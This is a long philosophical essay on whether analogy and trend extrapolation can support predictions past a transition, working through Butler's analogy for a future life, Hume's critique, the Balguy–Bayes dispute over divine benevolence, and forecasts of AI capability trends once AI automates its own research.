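# Forecasting past a transition with no precedent: what analogy and extrapolation can support, from Butler's future life to AI trends

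## What it means to predict beyond the range of experience

Measures of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do have risen steadily for years, and forecasters extend these trends to estimate what later systems will do. People have directed the research behind these gains. If AI systems come to do that research themselves, can forecasters still rely on the earlier trends?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review of the evidence written for the research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of its prose, and the human team checked the facts and references. One of its examples is the length of task that AI systems can complete, which doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. AI systems already write code and help to design experiments, but people ran the laboratories throughout the years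 this trend covers.

A transition is a change after which the conditions that produced an observed regularity may no longer hold. AI taking over AI research would be one, and death is another if anything comes after it. In both cases, we have to predict what happens after the transition using only observations made before it.

### Five terms

Enumerative induction means inferring that the next case, or every case, will be like the observed ones because the observed ones were alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* uses an example from the Scottish philosopher David Hume: bread of a certain appearance has always nourished those who ate it, so the next such loaf will too. The inference uses only past cases, so someone who knows nothing about wheat or digestion can make it.

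Analogy means inferring that two things alike in known respects are also alike in an unobserved one. For example, a cook whose old oven ran hot expects a new one of the same make to run hot as well. Such arguments differ enormously in strength, as two examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) show. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun, get their light from it and turn on their axes, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that living creatures inhabit them. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds structurally similar to morphine. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine, so he conjectured that it might also share morphine's narcotic effects. Tests on animals and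 then on people showed that it was an effective painkiller.

Schaumann had the better argument because of how the known properties relate to the inferred one, not because of the number of similarities. The philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished the similarities between two things from the relations among the properties within each. Sunlight has a good deal to do with life on Earth, but a moon has no obvious connection with it, so adding moons to the list does little to support Reid's conclusion. A drug's chemical structure plausibly has a lot to do with all of its effects. Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that analogical reasoning has no universal formal schema. If they are right, we can't judge an analogy by its form and have to ask what connects the known similarities to the inferred one.

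Extrapolation means extending a fitted pattern beyond the range of the data it was fitted to. Suppose a parent marks a child's height on a door frame every birthday from four to ten, and the marks rise from one metre by six centimetres a year. The line through them gives a reasonable 1.42 metres at age eleven, but it gives 2.56 metres at age thirty, which is far too tall. The marks were accurate and the line fitted them perfectly, so more careful measurement would not have prevented the error.

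Knowing the mechanism, meaning the causes that produce a regularity, would have helped. Children grow taller because their bones have growth plates, and those plates close towards the end of adolescence. Anyone who knows this can tell roughly where the line on the door frame stops being a guide, without having seen this child stop growing.

AI forecasters face the same choice. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, describes two common methods. One extrapolates from past capabilities and how fast they changed. The other reasons from the human brain's capabilities and resource use, the training data available in different fields, and the cost of giving a system feedback on different tasks. Erdil thinks extrapolating from current capabilities is not enough. That may be right, but a mechanism helps a forecaster only as far as it can be measured. Sarma and colleagues point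 out that estimates of the brain's computing capacity vary by orders of magnitude, and that modest changes to such inputs can move a predicted date by decades.

A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster compares with a new case to estimate what will happen. A family planning a new kitchen, for example, can ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took. Election forecasters have an unusually good reference class. In *Are we trending toward transformative AI*, an essay on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky cites the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, which had hundreds of polls and a model of how well polls had predicted earlier elections. For advanced AI, people disagree about which class to use. If it is general-purpose technologies such as electricity, productivity gains could take a long time, since in American manufacturing they trailed the first adoption of electric power by two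 to four decades. But software spreads over existing networks, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues cite both the electricity delay and ChatGPT's growth, and advise against assuming that the old delays will recur.

### Later, further, or different

"Beyond experience" can describe three quite different steps, and they don't carry the same risk.

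A prediction can be about a later time when conditions are still the same, as with a prediction about tomorrow's loaf from the same bakery. Karnofsky's example is forecasting when the world population will reach 10 billion. People can estimate population directly and already know it is growing, and he regards extending a long-running trend as one of the better ways to forecast.

A prediction can also go outside the observed range of conditions. A rubber band may stretch by the same amount for each of the first ten coins hung from it, but that is weak evidence about the hundredth, which may snap it. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher and economist, made a similar point about society. He wrote that generalisations that work well enough within narrow limits are "true or false according to times and circumstances", and that people who know only their own age go wrong when they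 treat its people and things as typical of people and things in general.

A prediction can also concern a new kind of case. A dog owner who agrees to look after a friend's parrot has no observations of parrots to extend, however long they have kept dogs, so they can't use enumerative induction or extrapolation. They can only reason by analogy and from what they know about how animals in general stay alive.

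A graph with dates along the bottom can hide whether a forecast stays within the conditions already observed. Spending, hardware and staff all change from year to year, so a point further to the right may lie well outside the conditions that produced the earlier points, even if only the date seems to have changed. Extending an AI curve by a few months, while people still run the laboratories and budgets grow as before, is a fairly ordinary forecast, but extending it to systems trained with a thousand times more computing power goes outside the observed range.

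Much of the dispute among forecasters is about whether AI systems doing the research would change conditions gradually or create conditions with no precedent. On the gradual view, which Sarma and colleagues attribute to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, AI will speed up research slightly, then modestly, and only later dramatically. Observers could then see conditions shift and correct the curve as they went. On the opposing view, once AI systems do the research, whatever the curve measures helps cause its own growth, and nothing in the earlier data resembles this. The gradual view seems easier to test because it implies that a small version of the effect should appear first.

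### Three forecasts that people run together

A river is rising behind an embankment. A hydrologist predicts that the water will reach the top by Thursday, an engineer predicts that the embankment will give way, and a third person uses a map of the town to predict which streets will flood. The gauge readings support the hydrologist's forecast but provide almost no evidence for the other two, which depend on the state of the embankment and the slope of the ground.

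Forecasts about transitions divide in the same way into three claims: that a trend will reach the level at which people expect a transition, that the transition will happen, and that certain consequences will follow. In practice, either of the first two can be true without the other. For example, a sound embankment can hold for days with water at its top, and a rotten one can fail while the river is still low.

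Writing about AI often combines all three in one sentence. Sarma and colleagues project that AI systems could carry out week-long subprojects by the late 2020s if the long-run trend in task length holds, or by late 2026 or early 2027 if a recent acceleration persists, "potentially unlocking the automated R&D feedback loop". The doubling rate supports the dates but not the "unlocking", which depends on what AI research consists of and on whether systems that can finish week-long pieces of it can take over the whole.

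The review describes three views of what would happen if AI took over AI research. Capabilities might improve quickly but continuously over some years, with visible effects along the way. A feedback loop might compress years of progress into months or weeks, perhaps inside a laboratory and out of public sight. Or shortages of hardware, data and theoretical insight might hold progress back for a decade or more, however much of the work AI does. People could agree about the trend and about when AI will take over the research, and still disagree about which of these would follow.

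Sarma and colleagues make a related distinction between the first existence of a capability, its use in widely available products, and its measurable effects on society. They apply it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level. They note that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. Their stages happen at different times, whereas the three claims in the embankment example need different evidence. A forecast about a single stage can involve all three kinds of claim. For example, a forecast that AGI will exist by 2030 may combine a projected trend with a guess about what will happen to that trend once AI systems start to contribute to it.

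Forecasts of AGI's arrival also can't be scored yet, because it hasn't happened, whereas anyone can score a six-month trend forecast after six months. In an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which Sarma and colleagues cite, experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past forecasts that had failed. A good record on short, well-specified questions is worth something, but when AGI will arrive is a different kind of question.

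### Hume's problem and a narrower one

Hume asked, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and again in a shorter version in 1748, what reasoning takes us from "bread has nourished us before" to "the next loaf will nourish us". The inference seems to need a principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which philosophers now call the Uniformity Principle. Pure logic can't establish it, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Experience can't either, since arguing that the principle will hold because it has held so far already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Hume concluded that custom, or habit, rather than reason, leads people to make such inferences. He did not deny that the inferences serve them well. Philosophers still disagree about whether this general problem of induction has an answer.

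Hume's argument about induction doesn't help with transitions, because it applies equally to every prediction. If it undermines a forecast of what AI will do after AI takes over its own research, it also undermines the everyday expectation that food will nourish us.

The question about transitions is narrower, and it arises even for someone who fully trusts ordinary induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who has been under 40 on every birthday so far. The pattern has no exceptions, but a 39-year-old who expected it to hold on the next birthday would be mistaken. Trusting induction must therefore mean projecting only some regularities, and Hume's principle does not determine which.

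The American philosopher Nelson Goodman made the difficulty more exact in 1955. He defined an object as "grue" if it is examined before a certain time *t* and is green, or is not examined before *t* and is blue. Every emerald examined before *t* is both green and grue. Enumerative induction therefore supports the conclusion that all emeralds are green and also the conclusion that all emeralds are grue, but the two conflict for any emerald first examined after *t*. A dispute about a real transition has the same structure, with two patterns that agree on all the data up to some point and diverge after it. The data alone can't settle such a dispute. Unlike Goodman's artificial example, a real transition comes with a reason, independent of the pattern, to suspect a change at that particular point.

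In probability theory, the doubt can also be expressed as a doubt about whether observations are "exchangeable", meaning that their order makes no difference to their probability. For example, drawing a white ball and then a black one from an urn is as likely as drawing the black one first. The encyclopedia describes exchangeability as a natural way to formalise Hume's assumption that the past resembles the future. Some well-known methods of predicting the next case from past ones rely on it, including the rule of succession, which is relevant to Charles Babbage's calculating engine. Someone who suspects a transition suspects that order does matter, because the cases before and after the change may come from different urns, and drawing more balls from the old urn can't settle whether they do.

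Several philosophers, including Elliott Sober, Norton and Samir Okasha, have concluded that no single principle of uniformity lies behind all inductive inferences, and that each inference rests on its own factual assumption. Whether this solves Hume's problem is controversial, since those assumptions also need support. It is still useful for the narrower question of predicting past a transition, because it suggests looking for the specific assumption that must still hold after the change, and for evidence that it will.

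Someone who doubts that a trend in AI ability will continue through a transition only needs to name something the trend has depended on that the transition would alter. This is easy to do, since the trend depends on money, hardware and researchers, and the researchers themselves would change. The burden might still seem to lie on whoever predicts a break, because, as the philosopher John Foster argued, a law limited to one period is inherently more puzzling than a law that holds at all times. That is a fair point about laws of nature, but it has much less force for a trend in AI ability, which nobody takes for such a law and which could break without any change in nature.

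But this only removes the support for the old curve, without giving the forecaster a new one or even showing which way the trend will bend. Progress might speed up once AI systems do the research, or it might stall at a step they can't speed up. Sarma and colleagues also raise the possibility that more automation may be needed just to maintain the current pace. The trend would then continue through the transition, and someone who had simply extended it would be right, although the past trend alone would not have justified the forecast.

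This report tests such inferences on eight cases from the eighteenth century to the present: two theological arguments, including Joseph Butler's case for a life after death; two thought experiments about regularities that break; two projections of long-run growth; and two current trends in AI. The earliest two cases are theological because their writers argued from ordinary experience to a future life and a God that nobody had observed. They had no data to fit, so they had to defend the inference itself.

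## Butler's argument from birth and metamorphosis to life after death

In 1736 the English clergyman Joseph Butler argued in *The Analogy of Religion to the Constitution and Course of Nature* that people probably survive death. He argued from facts that nobody disputed, such as that birds hatch, worms turn into flies and every adult was once an infant, rather than from scripture.

Butler's main opponents were deists, who believed that an intelligent God had made the world but doubted or denied that God had revealed anything further through scripture and miracles. One of them, Matthew Tindal, argued in 1730 that revelation was useless at best, and that people could live morally without expecting rewards and punishments after death. In *Butler's "Future State" and Hume's "Guide of Life"*, Paul Russell (2004) calls the *Analogy* the most acute of the many replies to Tindal. He also quotes C.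 D. Broad, a twentieth-century British philosopher, who thought the book perhaps the ablest argument for theism. Broad added that Butler took an intelligent creator for granted because he was arguing with deists, not atheists.

The chapter on a future life depends less on that assumption than the rest of the book does. Butler remarks that an atheist can account for a life after death as easily as for the present one. In this chapter he therefore has to persuade mainly by arguing from ordinary experience.

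### Evidence that comes in degrees

What Butler calls probable evidence comes in degrees, unlike a proof in geometry, which either works or fails. It ranges from the slightest presumption to "moral certainty", his term for an expectation without any doubt. Someone who sees the tide ebb and flow today has some reason, though "the lowest imaginable", to expect the same tomorrow, while people who have watched the tides for ages are fully assured of it.

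Butler held that we judge an event probable because it resembles events we have observed, as when we expect tomorrow's tide because we have seen earlier ones. Our confidence depends on whether such events have happened sometimes, usually or always in similar circumstances, and the argument is stronger when the likeness is closer and more complete. His word "analogy" therefore covers enumerative induction as well. He left it to logicians to explain why likeness should support belief at all, and he knew that this way of reasoning could mislead, since a prince from a hot country would use it to conclude that water never hardens.

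Butler called probability "the very guide of life" because creatures with limited knowledge have nothing better to go on. He thought a prudent person should act on evidence that favours one side even slightly, however doubtful they remain. When a great deal is at stake, he thought people sensibly act on chances well below even. Gomez, writing on the University of Otago's blog on early modern philosophy, gives the example of two roads home, one known to be safe and the other rumoured to be dangerous. It would be foolish to take the second road even if the chance of harm were low, and the traveller can avoid it without believing that anything bad would happen there.

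### From the womb to a future state

Butler starts with changes that living things visibly survive. Life in the womb and adult life are almost as different as any two states we can conceive, yet the same individual passes from one to the other. A worm that becomes a fly can move in ways it could not before, and a hatching bird enters a world new to it. Butler says that if we exist after death in a state as different from this one as this one is from the womb, that will only be another change of a kind we have already been through.

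These examples answer the objection that so violent a change must end the individual, but they don't give a reason to expect survival. Butler finds that reason in continuance, the principle that things will probably go on as they are unless we have some reason to think they will change. He thinks this is our only natural reason for expecting the world to carry on tomorrow, or any ordinary object to last another moment. We have powers of perception and action before death, so he concludes that we should presume they will continue through death unless we have reason to think that death destroys them.

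He then argues that we have no such reason. It would have to come either from understanding what death is or from observing what happens to creatures that die. But we know death only by some of its effects, such as the decay of flesh and bone, and we don't know what our living powers depend on. We also can't follow an animal past its death to see what becomes of it. Once it dies, we no longer have evidence that it can perceive and act, but Butler says this isn't evidence that it has lost those powers.

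Butler also gives a shorter version of the argument. If we were certain that death did not destroy our powers, our survival would be almost certain, because we would not suppose that something unconnected with death destroyed them at the same instant. He concludes that if we merely have no ground for thinking that death destroys us, our survival must be highly probable.

This doesn't follow. The first half shows that the probability of surviving is about equal to the probability that death doesn't destroy us, but not how large that probability is. Someone with no reason to think a sealed box contains a coin can't conclude that the box is very probably empty. If survival is highly probable, the reason has to be the presumption of continuance.

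### Lost limbs, spectacles and sleep

We have an obvious reason to expect a change at death, because everyone we have known to think or feel had a living body. Butler spends much of the chapter arguing that a person does not depend on their body in the way this suggests.

People lose limbs and remain themselves. Their bodies also replace matter all the time, so an adult may already have lost the whole of the body they had as an infant. Butler argues that if we survived that loss, we may also survive losing the body we have now. He says it doesn't matter that the first loss was gradual and the second will be more sudden. But it does matter if a person needs a working body at every moment, because gradual replacement leaves them with one throughout and death does not.

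Butler's argument from the sense organs is stronger. He says that we see with our eyes in the same sense as we see with spectacles, and that a lame man's foot doesn't decide where to walk any more than his staff does. He adds that in dreams we perceive things without using our external senses. If eyes and legs are instruments, then losing them need not harm whoever was using them. This is a good argument about eyes and legs, but it doesn't extend to the brain. Someone who has lost a leg can still decide to cross the room, whereas a brain injury can damage the ability to decide. Butler acknowledges that he hasn't traced perception all the way to whatever does the perceiving.

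Butler comes closest to discussing the brain when he discusses illness. Some people who die of disease keep their memory, reason and affections to the last moment. He infers that a disease that leaves these powers intact until death probably does not destroy them by killing the patient, and that other kinds of death are therefore unlikely to destroy them either.

Other diseases wreck the mind long before they kill. Butler holds that such cases don't count against him, because the effects of body and mind on each other don't show that one perishes with the other. But if lucid deaths are evidence that the mind is independent of the body, confused ones must be evidence that it isn't. Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that minds can outlast bodies, and expects half of all dying patients to stay lucid. If learning that a particular patient stayed lucid would raise their estimate to 60%, learning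 that the patient did not must lower it to 40%, because the two possible estimates must average to the original 50%. People can disagree about how much either observation should change the estimate.

Butler uses sleep and fainting to distinguish suspending a power from destroying it. A person can't reason while asleep but hasn't lost the power to reason. So even if death stopped us from thinking, he says, we couldn't conclude that it had destroyed our ability to think. The distinction is sound, but we know that sleepers keep their powers because they wake up and use them, and nobody has seen the dead do the same.

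The argument from the unity of consciousness relies much less on observation. Butler assumes that destroying something means taking it apart. A person's awareness of their own existence seems to have no parts, since it makes no sense for half of it to be here and the other half across the room. He infers that whatever has this awareness has no parts either, and that death therefore can't destroy it. He draws an analogy with a particle whose motion is indivisible. Such a particle would have to be indivisible too, because otherwise one half could move while the other stayed still.

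Butler concedes that no experiment could properly prove this. It also isn't clear that an indivisible power must belong to an indivisible thing. A clock's ability to keep time can't be divided into parts, but the clock can, and breaking it destroys the ability. Something without parts might also cease to exist without breaking up, as a musical note does when it fades.

### Changes seen from one side

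People have often watched a caterpillar become a chrysalis and a butterfly emerge from it, so they can say with confidence that the animal survives the change. With death they see only the beginning, however many deaths they observe. Butler's own measure is how often similar events have happened, and people have observed no cases of survival after death.

His examples also come from a reference class that includes only survivors. Being crushed in the egg is a great change for a bird, and so is being eaten for a caterpillar, but we call these changes deaths and leave them off the list of transformations. Butler could answer that the crushed bird has only passed out of sight, as people do when they die. The bird would then count neither for nor against him, but we still couldn't infer from the transformations he lists how often creatures survive great changes in general.

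Birth and metamorphosis also differ from death in that a living body keeps working throughout and carries the individual through the change. The caterpillar stays alive inside the chrysalis, and the butterfly's body develops out of the caterpillar's. A baby's heart beats before, during and after birth. At death the body stops working, so death lacks the feature that best explains survival in Butler's examples. The analogy between morphine and meperidine did not have this problem, because the two drugs shared the relevant chemical structure.

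Butler seems to think he could drop the examples and rely on the presumption of continuance alone. He calls it "abundantly sufficient to act upon" by itself, and says that the examples confirm it. But the presumption only holds where we have no reason to expect a change, so the argument depends on what counts as a reason. Butler asks anyone who doubts survival to show a connection between death and the destruction of a living being, and he doesn't think the fact that minds have always come with living bodies is enough to show one. This standard is much stricter than the one he applies to the tides, where constant repetition was enough for full assurance.

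Butler has a fair answer to the objection that we only ever find minds with bodies. We detect other people's minds only through what their bodies do, so we would always find the two together even if minds could exist without bodies. This weakens the evidence from the association alone, but it does much less to weaken the evidence from injuries and illnesses that change someone's memory or judgement while they can still talk to us.

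Critics had already complained that this reasoning would make animals immortal as well. Butler sees no difficulty in this, since animals might have hidden capacities, as human infants do, or immortal creatures that never become rational might have some use in the universe. He thinks only people who imagine they understand the whole system of things would press the question of where all the animals would go. Many readers will find an afterlife for worms hard to believe in, but Butler's position is consistent.

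Plants are a harder case for Butler. He rejects the poets' comparison of human beings to the flowers of the field because plants lack perception and action, the only things whose continuance he is asking about. That is a sensible reason for not arguing from the death of a flower to the death of a person. But he stated the presumption of continuance for everything, so it ought to cover an oak's power to grow. An oak that has been felled and burned no longer grows, but if the argument from sleep is good, this shows only that the power is no longer in use.

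When fire destroys an oak, we think its power of growth is gone, even though we haven't traced what happened to that power. Butler needs a reason why the same thinking doesn't apply when an animal dies, and his only one is that the perceiving being is separate from its body. Without that claim, the presumption of continuance gives no more reason to think a dead person's powers survive than to think a burnt oak's do.

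### The history of another world

In the second part of the book, Butler defends Christianity against the objection that revelation and miracles are unlike anything in the known course of nature. He replies that the part of the universe we know is a mere point compared with the whole, and that analogy gives us no reason to presume the rest is like it. A doctrine therefore isn't less credible for describing something unfamiliar. He applies this to the claim that God gave humans a revelation when they first appeared on earth. We don't know what ordinarily happens when a world is first populated, so we can't call a revelation at that time a departure from the ordinary.

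Butler adds that to argue from analogy about such an event, a person would have to know of a parallel case, such as the history of another world in circumstances like ours, and nobody does.

Butler's rule that his opponents must supply a parallel case is excellent, but it raises a problem for his own chapter on death. A parallel case there would be another death whose aftermath somebody had observed, and Butler himself says that we can't trace any living being beyond death. It is fair to ask whether he can exempt his own argument from the rule.

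Butler's argument can support part of what he wants to show. If analogy needs a parallel case, nobody can use it to show that death is the end, just as nobody can use it to show that there was no early revelation. The hatching bird then only has to show that a creature can pass into a very different state and still be the same creature, which it can do without being a close parallel to death.

The claim that survival is probable is harder to defend. I think Butler's best argument would be that continuance concerns a thing we already know to exist, so it doesn't require comparing a known region with an unknown one. We don't need the history of another world to expect a table to be there in the morning. But Butler himself describes the presumption of continuance as a kind of probability from analogy, and we do have parallel cases for the table, since it has been there after every previous night.

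Butler could instead offer birth as the parallel case for death, but then he would have to let his opponents use equally loose parallels. They might argue that people have founded many colonies without instructions from heaven, so the first human beings probably received none either. If Butler wants to keep holding them to his strict rule, he has to give up the claim that birth and metamorphosis make survival likely.

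Butler's argument depends more on the next life resembling this one when he describes what the next life will contain. In later chapters, he argues that we already live under a kind of moral government, because prudence and virtue tend to bring satisfaction, and folly and vice tend to bring trouble. He admits that the pattern is imperfect, but thinks it reasonable to expect that God will continue this government and complete it in a future state. He also argues that this life prepares us for the next, much as childhood prepares us for adult life.

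To draw conclusions about the fate of the virtuous after death, Butler needs the next world to work much like this one. But he uses the examples of birth and hatching to prepare us for a world that might be utterly different. Even a very clever unborn child could learn almost nothing in the womb about wages or law courts. Taking birth more seriously as a model for death therefore leaves us less able to say how the next life treats the virtuous.

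### Hume on custom and the next life

Hume published the first two books of his *Treatise* less than three years after Butler's *Analogy* came out. Scholars have usually read the account of probability in the *Treatise* as a contribution to the theory of knowledge, with little direct bearing on religion. Russell argues that Hume also meant it to discredit arguments for a future life, particularly Butler's.

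Russell separates two assumptions that Butler treats as one. We assume that the future in this world will resemble its past when we expect the sun to rise tomorrow, but we assume that a state outside this world will resemble it too when we expect rewards in heaven. Hume's problem of induction applies equally to both assumptions, so it can't distinguish them. Russell finds the difference in Hume's positive account of how people form beliefs about the future.

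On Hume's account, we believe by custom. After seeing one kind of event follow another many times, we can't see the first without forming a lively idea of the second, and this liveliness is what he means by belief. Custom works well for familiar things, such as the sun rising or bread nourishing us. It gives little support to belief in a future life, because we have only an obscure idea of how we could exist without our bodies, and because that life would be so unlike this one. Hume thought this lack of resemblance weakened belief more than the remoteness of the event did. He also thought people's conduct showed how weak their belief was, since even those who profess to believe in heaven and hell care more about the pleasures and pains of this life.

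Some evidence suggests that Hume had Butler in mind. He certainly knew the *Analogy*, because he borrows a distinction from it in the second book of the *Treatise*. In December 1737 he wrote to Lord Kames that he wanted to meet Butler, and that he was cutting the "nobler parts" from his manuscript to make it less offensive before showing it to Butler. In a summary of the *Treatise* published in 1740, he wrote that custom, not reason, is the guide of life, which sounds very like a retort to Butler's remark about probability. Russell also points out that Hume took up a question Butler had set aside, about the foundation of probable reasoning.

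This evidence makes it plausible, but not certain, that Hume was aiming at Butler. Hume doesn't name Butler in the relevant discussion, and a note in Russell's article records Ian Hacking's suggestion that the saying about probability goes back to a book of 1675. George Turnbull had also used a similar argument for a future life in 1732. Russell accepts that Butler was probably not the only target, and says that Hume's argument would apply to the *Analogy* even if Hume hadn't read it. It seems clear that Hume was attacking arguments of this kind, since he explicitly discusses belief in a future life.

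It is also unclear how much Hume's argument weakens Butler's. If Hume is only explaining why people find a future life hard to believe in, Butler could agree. He had already called the imagination "that forward, delusive faculty" and asked readers not to mistake its limits for evidence. Similarly, our inability to vividly imagine the distance to a star has no bearing on how far away it is.

Hume also wrote that an observation loses force when we apply it to cases that do not exactly resemble the original, although it may still support some degree of probability. This objection is more damaging because Butler had said much the same thing in his own Introduction. As Russell reads it, Hume's criticism doesn't make Butler's inference unreasonable or even improbable, but it leaves Butler with a weak probability when he had promised a conclusive practical proof.

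### Acting on a possibility

A weak probability may be all that Butler needs. In his preface he sets out to prove only that it is "not so clear a case, that there is nothing in" Christianity. At the end of the chapter on a future life, he says that showing such a life to be credible serves the purposes of religion as well as proving it would. Read this way, his argument is a reply to people who treat the subject as a joke, rather than a forecast. He tells them that they have no right to be so sure, and that a great deal is at stake.

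It can make sense to prepare for an event without expecting it to happen. Suppose a house worth £300,000 has a one in 500 chance of burning down this year. The average loss is £600 a year, so full insurance at £500 is worth buying, even though the owner expects no fire. In the same way, someone might take the possibility of a future life into account without thinking it likely.

This is a good defence of part of what Butler wrote, but he went beyond the modest claim. An old encyclopaedia entry, reproduced as Chest of Books' *Joseph Butler Part 3*, divides his argument into two questions: whether experience forbids us to admit immortality as a possibility, and whether it gives us any probable reason to infer that immortality is a fact. Butler answers no to the first and yes to the second. In the same chapter he speaks of a "high probability" that our powers will continue, and claims to have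 proved a future life "to a very considerable degree of probability". Such a forecast needs much better evidence than a credible possibility does. His arguments support the first answer reasonably well but give little support to the second.

Even the modest version needs more than the possibility of surviving death. Someone preparing for a future life also has to know what conduct will help them there, in the way that the owner of the house knows a fire policy pays out after a fire and Gomez's traveller knows which road is safe. Russell notes the resemblance to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that it is prudent to live as a believer because so much is at stake if God exists. The wager has the same gap. If we know only that a future life is possible, it might reward something other than virtue, or nothing at all.

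Butler answers that God already favours virtue in this life and can be expected to continue. The deists Broad had in mind already believed in an intelligent creator, and those who also believed he was just had accepted much of this answer. Anyone else would want to know how Butler could infer God's character from this world and then use it to predict what God will do in another. Hume attacked that step in section XI of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*.

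## Balguy and Hume on predicting from an inferred cause

Someone who wants to know what a future life would be like can infer from the world what kind of God made it, and then predict what that God will do in cases nobody has observed. A detective reasons this way when she infers from mud on a carpet that the gardener was there, and then searches the shed because of what she knows about gardeners. Butler instead compares death directly with other changes, birth and hatching. Inferring a cause seems to offer more, since it might let us predict things quite unlike anything we have observed.

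John Balguy (1686–1748) and his son Thomas (1716–1795) were English clergymen who wrote about God's character. John published *Divine Rectitude* anonymously in 1730. Thomas published *Divine Benevolence Asserted* in 1781 as a reply to "ancient and modern sceptics". According to the entry *Balguy, Thomas* in an old biographical dictionary, the book was part of a larger work on natural religion that he did not live to finish. Samuel Halifax dedicated an edition of Butler's *Analogy* to Thomas.

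Thomas Bayes (1731), now famous for a theorem about probability, replied to the father's book in *Divine Benevolence*, a pamphlet about what God wants. He quoted the book at length in order to refute it, and his reply illustrates the inference.

### One world and two accounts of its maker

John Balguy thought all of God's moral perfections came down to rectitude, which meant always acting according to the truth and reason of things. He looked partly at the world to find out what God aims at. If God had wanted only happiness, Balguy argued, he would have produced as much of it as possible at all times and in all places, and as far as we can judge he hasn't. Creatures also differ greatly in their powers, and Balguy thought making them more equal would probably have made them happier but would have spoiled the order of the whole. He concluded that God values order and beauty for their own sake,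 and may have other purposes that we can't conceive of.

Balguy also made claims about cases nobody has observed. If the universe contained only one moral agent, who was wicked and could not be reformed, punishing him would improve or deter nobody, but Balguy had no doubt that God would do it. He held that God gives perfect happiness only to creatures who have gone through a state of trial, in which they met temptation and could have failed. He thought an untried creature had earned neither reward nor punishment, so it would be wrong to treat it like one that had proved faithful.

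Only part of Balguy's argument rests on observation. He infers that God loves order from the order in the world, but he expects God to punish the lone sinner because he thinks punishing wickedness is right in itself. Someone who disagreed with him about punishment would make a different prediction from the same observations.

Bayes disagreed. He argued that God must have meant many creatures to be happy, because he made them capable of happiness and provided generously for them, and nothing suggests that he meant them to suffer. God also made people approve of kindness, which would be odd if he did not care about happiness himself. Bayes argued that God has no aims separate from happiness, because an action that makes nobody better or worse off is indifferent, and a wise being has no reason to choose it. On this view, beauty is worth creating only because it gives pleasure or comes with something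 useful.

Bayes therefore expected God to spare the lone sinner if punishment would do no good. He also saw no reason why God couldn't make some creatures perfectly happy from the start. They might understand their own interests so clearly that they would avoid doing wrong as surely as a sane person avoids putting a hand in the fire. God wouldn't need to test them, because he can see their characters directly. Bayes added that few good people leave this life virtuous enough for perfect happiness. If they can't improve after death, they will never be fit for it, and if they can, virtue can grow without a state of trial.

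The two men agreed that a wise God made the world they saw, but disagreed about what he would do elsewhere. Observing more animals or flowers would not have settled the question, because each man could explain both the animals' happiness and the flowers' beauty. Their dispute resembles the one about whether emeralds are green or grue, although in their case both hypotheses had serious defenders.

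Bayes also complained that Balguy's account was useless for prediction. If we know only that God will do what is fit, we can't tell what he will do until we know what makes an action fit. And if God has unknown purposes that can outweigh our happiness, we can't be sure he won't destroy it altogether. Similarly, an employee who knows that her manager likes her, but knows nothing about the company's other plans, can't tell whether she will have a job next year. Bayes admitted that this didn't directly disprove Balguy's account, since an alarming view of God might still be true.

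His own account runs into a similar difficulty when he explains why the world isn't happier. He says that "the greatest possible happiness" makes no more sense than "the largest possible triangle", so God was not obliged to create any particular amount. God decides how much happiness each creature is capable of, and his goodness inclines him to give the created world as much as it can hold. This answers Balguy, but it makes God's goodness compatible with very modest worlds as well as splendid ones, so we can't infer from that goodness alone that the next world will be splendid.

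### Hume's ten-ounce weight

Hume objected to the whole method in *Of a Particular Providence and of a Future State*, section XI of the *Enquiry*. The section is a conversation with a friend who imagines the philosopher Epicurus defending himself before the people of Athens. Epicurus denies that the gods govern human affairs or that there is a future life, and his accusers say that this endangers morality. Epicurus accepts, for the sake of argument, that the order of nature shows an intelligent maker, and asks what else his accusers can infer from that.

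He answers that they can learn nothing new. When we infer a cause from an effect, we may credit the cause only with what it needs to produce that effect. If one side of a scale rises with ten ounces on it, the other side must hold more than ten ounces, but we have no reason to think it holds more than a hundred. Someone who has seen one picture by the painter Zeuxis can infer that he was skilled with colours, but not that he could also carve marble. In the same way, we can infer from the world only that its maker has as much power, intelligence and goodness as appear in it. Anyone who assumes more goodness and predicts a better world from it is relying on their own assumption.

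Epicurus applies this to divine justice. If the world shows that the gods reward virtue and punish vice, he says, their justice is already satisfied. If it doesn't, we have no reason to call them just. If it shows only partial justice, we should credit them with that much and no more. This last reply applies directly to Butler, who saw partial justice in the world and expected God to complete it in a future life.

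Epicurus goes too far when he says that the justice we see is satisfied. The scale shows that the hidden weight is more than ten ounces, but not that it is only slightly more. By his own rule he should say that we can't tell whether God will do more. Elsewhere in the speech he accepts that God may have qualities we have never seen in action, though he calls this a mere possibility. Pointing out that it is only a possibility is enough to answer Butler, who needed a reason to expect complete justice.

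A believer might reply that perfect goodness is a simpler hypothesis than goodness of exactly the degree we observe, and simplicity does count in favour of a hypothesis. But Hume's Epicurus points out that the world is full of disorder, which perfect goodness would not lead us to expect, so believers have to explain it. Some say that stubborn matter limited God, or that he had to act through general laws, as Bayes had argued. The better such an explanation works, the less reason we have to expect a future world without disorder, because the same limits might apply there.

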